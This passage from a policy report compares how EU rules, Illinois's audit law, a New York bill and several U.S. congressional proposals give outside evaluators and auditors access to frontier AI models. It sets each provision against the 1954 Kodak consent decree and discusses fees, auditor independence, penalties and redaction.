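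The regulation also covers some ways a developer could comply badly. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access, which matters for long tests. Two hundred attempts at a five-hour hacking exercise take about six weeks if run one at a time, but about four days if run ten at a time. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the test, so that the developer does not learn the questions.

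If the Commission uses outside experts, it chooses them itself, normally through a public call or from a standing list. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice.

The Commission weighs these factors, and a past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility is probably necessary, because most people with experience testing frontier models gained it under an agreement with a developer. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would count against Accenture, and the Commission would also have to consider METR's free use of Anthropic's models.

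The regulation sets no fee. The Commission presumably pays the experts it appoints, while the developer bears the cost of providing access. Neither text requires the Commission to publish its findings, and the experts must keep the developer's secrets. The public could therefore learn less from a European evaluation than from METR's work, even if the evaluation were much deeper than anything METR has done.

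### A code for independent testers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code agrees to give "sufficient numbers" of outside evaluators free access to its most advanced model versions, including those with minimal safeguards. It also agrees not to train its models on the evaluators' questions and answers without their consent.

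Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against people who test and publish in good faith. This promise is close to the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings to pressure the company. They must also follow the company's disclosure rules, which must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

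These terms are part of monitoring after release, so they do not guarantee anyone earlier access. The company still selects the evaluators, but it must publish its criteria. A rejected applicant could at least compare itself with those criteria, which it usually cannot do now.

A company does not have to provide this access if equivalently safe models are available. This exception makes sense when a new model is no riskier than one outsiders can already examine. But if the company decides which models are equivalent, it is making the kind of judgment that outside testing is supposed to check.

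The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for these models until August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There is little evidence yet of how the Commission will treat a company that signs the Code but admits very few evaluators.

### What an Illinois auditor gets to see

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting, but neither required an annual audit. The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

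The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

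The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires an annual audit of the developer's compliance with its duties to write, follow and publish a safety framework and to report on its models. DLA Piper (2026) describes these audits more broadly, as audits of AI models. The Senate adopted this amendment and two later ones, so the final wording may differ in places.

Under the Illinois provision, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The provision does not mention running the model, seeing its weights or testing a version without safeguards, so it appears to give auditors material about compliance but no right of access to the model itself.

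An auditor who doubted a published test result could argue that rerunning the test was reasonably necessary. If the developer replied that its records were enough, the auditor would have little recourse, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

A developer can also pass a compliance audit by promising little testing. Suppose one developer's framework promises 200 attempts at each dangerous task and its staff make only 150, while another promises ten and makes ten. Only the first has broken its promise, although it tested much more thoroughly. The Illinois text requires a framework to cover ten subjects, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds, but does not set a minimum amount of testing.

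The Act may still help evaluators indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none would have to disclose that, which would clear up blank entries like those for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so early testing does not trigger the duty to publish.

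The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The fines are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. The maximum European fine for a company with the same revenue would be about 15 million euros, and it would be higher for larger companies.

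### New York's bill and the July FRONTIER Act

Two bills would require similar audits but give outsiders more power. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), in May, and it has a counterpart in the Assembly, A11636. The second is the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It sets duties for large developers and adds further duties for very large ones.

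| | Illinois | New York bill | FRONTIER, large developers | FRONTIER, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the outsider | Did the developer follow the Act's rules on frameworks and reports? | Did it follow its own framework, and are its redactions and public statements sound? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, at a level the state sets by regulation | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
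| Who can do it | A competent auditor with no financial tie | From 2029, only verifiers the state has accredited | A competent auditor with no financial tie | Only verifiers with a federal license |
| How often | Every year | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The verifier publishes a summary, and the state can inspect the full report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |

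The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provision repeats much of the Illinois clause almost word for word but adds "records, personnel, systems" to the list of what the auditor can access. The addition suggests its drafters thought "materials" might be too narrow. The bill does not define access to systems, but it could reasonably include running a test.

For very large developers, the bill would also have had the verifier judge whether a company's promises were adequate, rather than whether the company kept them. The developer that promised ten attempts could then fail even if it made all ten. The verifier would have had to examine the company's internal use of its models as well as its public products, and to report any important limit on its own access.

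New York's bill is less ambitious about what verifiers judge, but it handles redactions better because it would require the verifier to decide whether the developer's redactions were legitimate. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's November assessment. Under a rule like New York's, someone who had read the unredacted text would have to report whether such removals were justified. The bill does not yet set its most important term, the level of access verifiers need. The state office would have until July 2028 to decide that.

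New York would cap penalties at the same $1 million and $3 million as Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency and audit duties and count each day as a new violation, so a developer that hired an auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million.

The bills also define a large developer differently. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This could include a laboratory with a powerful model but few customers, while Illinois would exclude that laboratory until its revenue grew.

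### What Congress is considering now

The July FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft included mandatory third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress had passed it quickly, that clause might have blocked the first Illinois audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors introduced the frontier oversight part of the 269-page draft as a separate bill seven weeks after releasing it.

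Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

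| Proposal | Who tests | Before release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer needs approval | Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |

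The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, with evaluators testing models before a company used them internally or released them. But the evaluators would work for the government, so the draft would do less than the other two to create work for independent organizations. The Kodak decree made room for other businesses to develop film instead of giving that work to the government.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress passed it in January, government testing would probably not begin until the middle of 2028, after the first Illinois audits were due.

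Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by an earlier date, December 31, 2026. The agreement sets no date for the audits themselves, so a company could sign a contract that day and keep its promise without showing the auditor anything until summer. The companies will also "aim" to have independent board committees meet to review compliance by the end of January.

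### Matching the decree's clauses

The next table pairs each of Kodak's main duties with the closest AI provision. The matches are this report's own, and some of the provisions come from bills that may never pass.

| Kodak's duty | Nearest AI provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sell film and processing separately | None | Developers do not sell evaluation to their users |
| License patents to any applicant | The EU Code's promise not to retaliate against good-faith testers | It protects testing but does not give every applicant deeper access |
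| Supply manuals for $100 | Unredacted safety documents for auditors in Illinois | They describe the company's safety practices, not how to test its model well |
| Send technical advisers | None. The July FRONTIER Act's access to staff comes closest | Employees would answer an auditor's questions but have no duty to teach |
| Allow plant visits | Government evaluators inside companies, in the SAFE AI Act draft | Only government staff would have this right |
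| Supply chemicals and materials | The European Commission's power to set the speed and capacity of access | It applies only to the Commission's own evaluations |
| Offer an easier-to-process film in every size | Versions with minimal safeguards, under the EU Code | Only selected evaluators get them, while anyone could buy Ektachrome |
| Show after seven years that independents compete | None. New York's annual review of its rules comes closest | The review would set no target for the developer to meet |
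| Sell plants if they do not | None. Powers to block a model come closest | They respond to a dangerous model, not to a shortage of evaluators |

The lack of an equivalent to separate sale matters little, because a separate price for testing would not give outsiders access to a closed model. The other three rows marked "none" matter more because they cover the help that made Kodak's rivals competent, the test of whether that help had worked, and the threat that gave Kodak a reason to make it work.

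### Help, fees and deadlines

None of the provisions described here gives an evaluator the right to ask a developer's engineers for help in running a test. The European regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an evaluation, which should stop a developer from supplying a connection that keeps failing. But a low score may also result from the evaluator not knowing which instructions or software the model needs to do its best work. A developer that doesn't share this information has not impeded the test.

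The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting access, to learn about its internal testing and safeguards. It could use the dialogue to ask how the developer gets the best performance from its model, but the developer would not have to share the same information with METR or a university.

Under the decree, photofinishers paid Kodak for licenses and manuals, so the decree had to keep Kodak's prices low enough for them to enter the market. Under the audit laws, developers pay the auditors, so the danger is that an auditor will charge too little to do a thorough job or will depend too much on the developer. Illinois and New York would ban payments that depend on the result, but neither text sets fees or collects the money into a common fund. The audit laws also do nothing to lower the price for an academic who wants to test a model at her own expense. Only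 the EU Code provides for free access, and only if a signatory selects her.

The AI laws set many deadlines, nearly all for documents or contracts, such as when a developer must hire an auditor or publish a report. The decree also had a deadline for a result, its seven-year test of competition.

In one respect, the July FRONTIER Act reversed the decree's incentive. Its assessments of very large developers would begin a year after the government first licensed a verifier with the capacity to take on the work, so they would never begin if no qualified verifier appeared. Kodak had a reason to help competitors get established before its deadline, whereas a developer that disliked outside assessment would have a reason to hire the best candidates before they could start a verification company. The developer probably could not keep this up for long in a growing market, but it would benefit from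 any delay.

Neither New York's bill nor the European regulation has an end date, which is easier to defend than making the 1954 decree permanent would have been. Once photofinishing became competitive, customers no longer needed Kodak to teach anyone. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not become less dangerous because more organizations can measure it. Duties meant to increase the number of evaluators, such as training, could reasonably expire while the right to test continued.

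Laws without an end date still need a way to change. New York would require its state office to review the rules every year, looking at the market for verifiers and at gaps in the verifiers' work. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the computing threshold for frontier models. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with computing below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

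### Objections to mandatory audits

The simplest objection to audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the least demanding kind, which is at most 0.12 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. Illinois does not require audits of smaller companies. Senior engineers' time may cost more than the auditor's fee, and a company could need slightly different audits for several governments. Illinois addresses this duplication by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one.

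Brundage and colleagues expect their two most thorough kinds of audit to cost several million dollars a year, which could be more than the largest fine in Illinois. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. A legislature that wanted such thorough audits would therefore have reason to set larger penalties, but this is not an objection to the cheaper audits Illinois requires.

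There may also be too few auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That is a short time to train specialists, but with a fixed date, auditing firms at least know there will be customers.

The work may require fewer people than it seems. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. One such study a year at each of the six companies in the White House agreement would take between three and four full-time people, and ten a year at each would take about 35. These figures leave out managers, travel and failed attempts, but they suggest that the shortage is mainly of people with rare skills, such as knowledge of both AI and virology, rather than of staff in general. The July FRONTIER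 Act would let a verifier hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work, so several verifiers could share one virologist.

A more serious worry is that auditors will be lenient with the companies that hire them. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, and auditors know this. New York's accreditation would exclude the worst candidates, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the rest. The European Commission avoids the problem by making its own appointments. An American law could also have the government appoint the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

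Supporters of licensed verifiers hope competition will keep the verifiers honest. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backed the July FRONTIER Act, called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under that bill, a verifier could lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

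This incentive is weaker when failures are rare. If a careless verifier's approvals had a 1 percent chance each year of leading to a visible disaster, it would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10). By then it might have taken many customers from stricter competitors. A regulator would have to inspect verifiers' work rather than just wait for failures.

Developers also object that audits expose their secrets. The Illinois text lets them require auditors to work on the company's premises and restrict how auditors copy material or take notes. These rules protect the company, but too many could ruin the audit, because an auditor has to describe the methods used and the information reviewed, which is hard to do accurately from memory. The July FRONTIER Act has a better rule for its licensed verifiers, because security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored"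 to protecting secrets.

The public, by contrast, might reasonably complain that it will see too little. Under the Illinois text, developers can redact both the published report and the copy that state officials request. They have to explain each redaction, but nobody without the full report can check the explanation. New York's bill would let the state inspect the unredacted version. If Illinois did the same, its officials could at least find out whether a developer had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.
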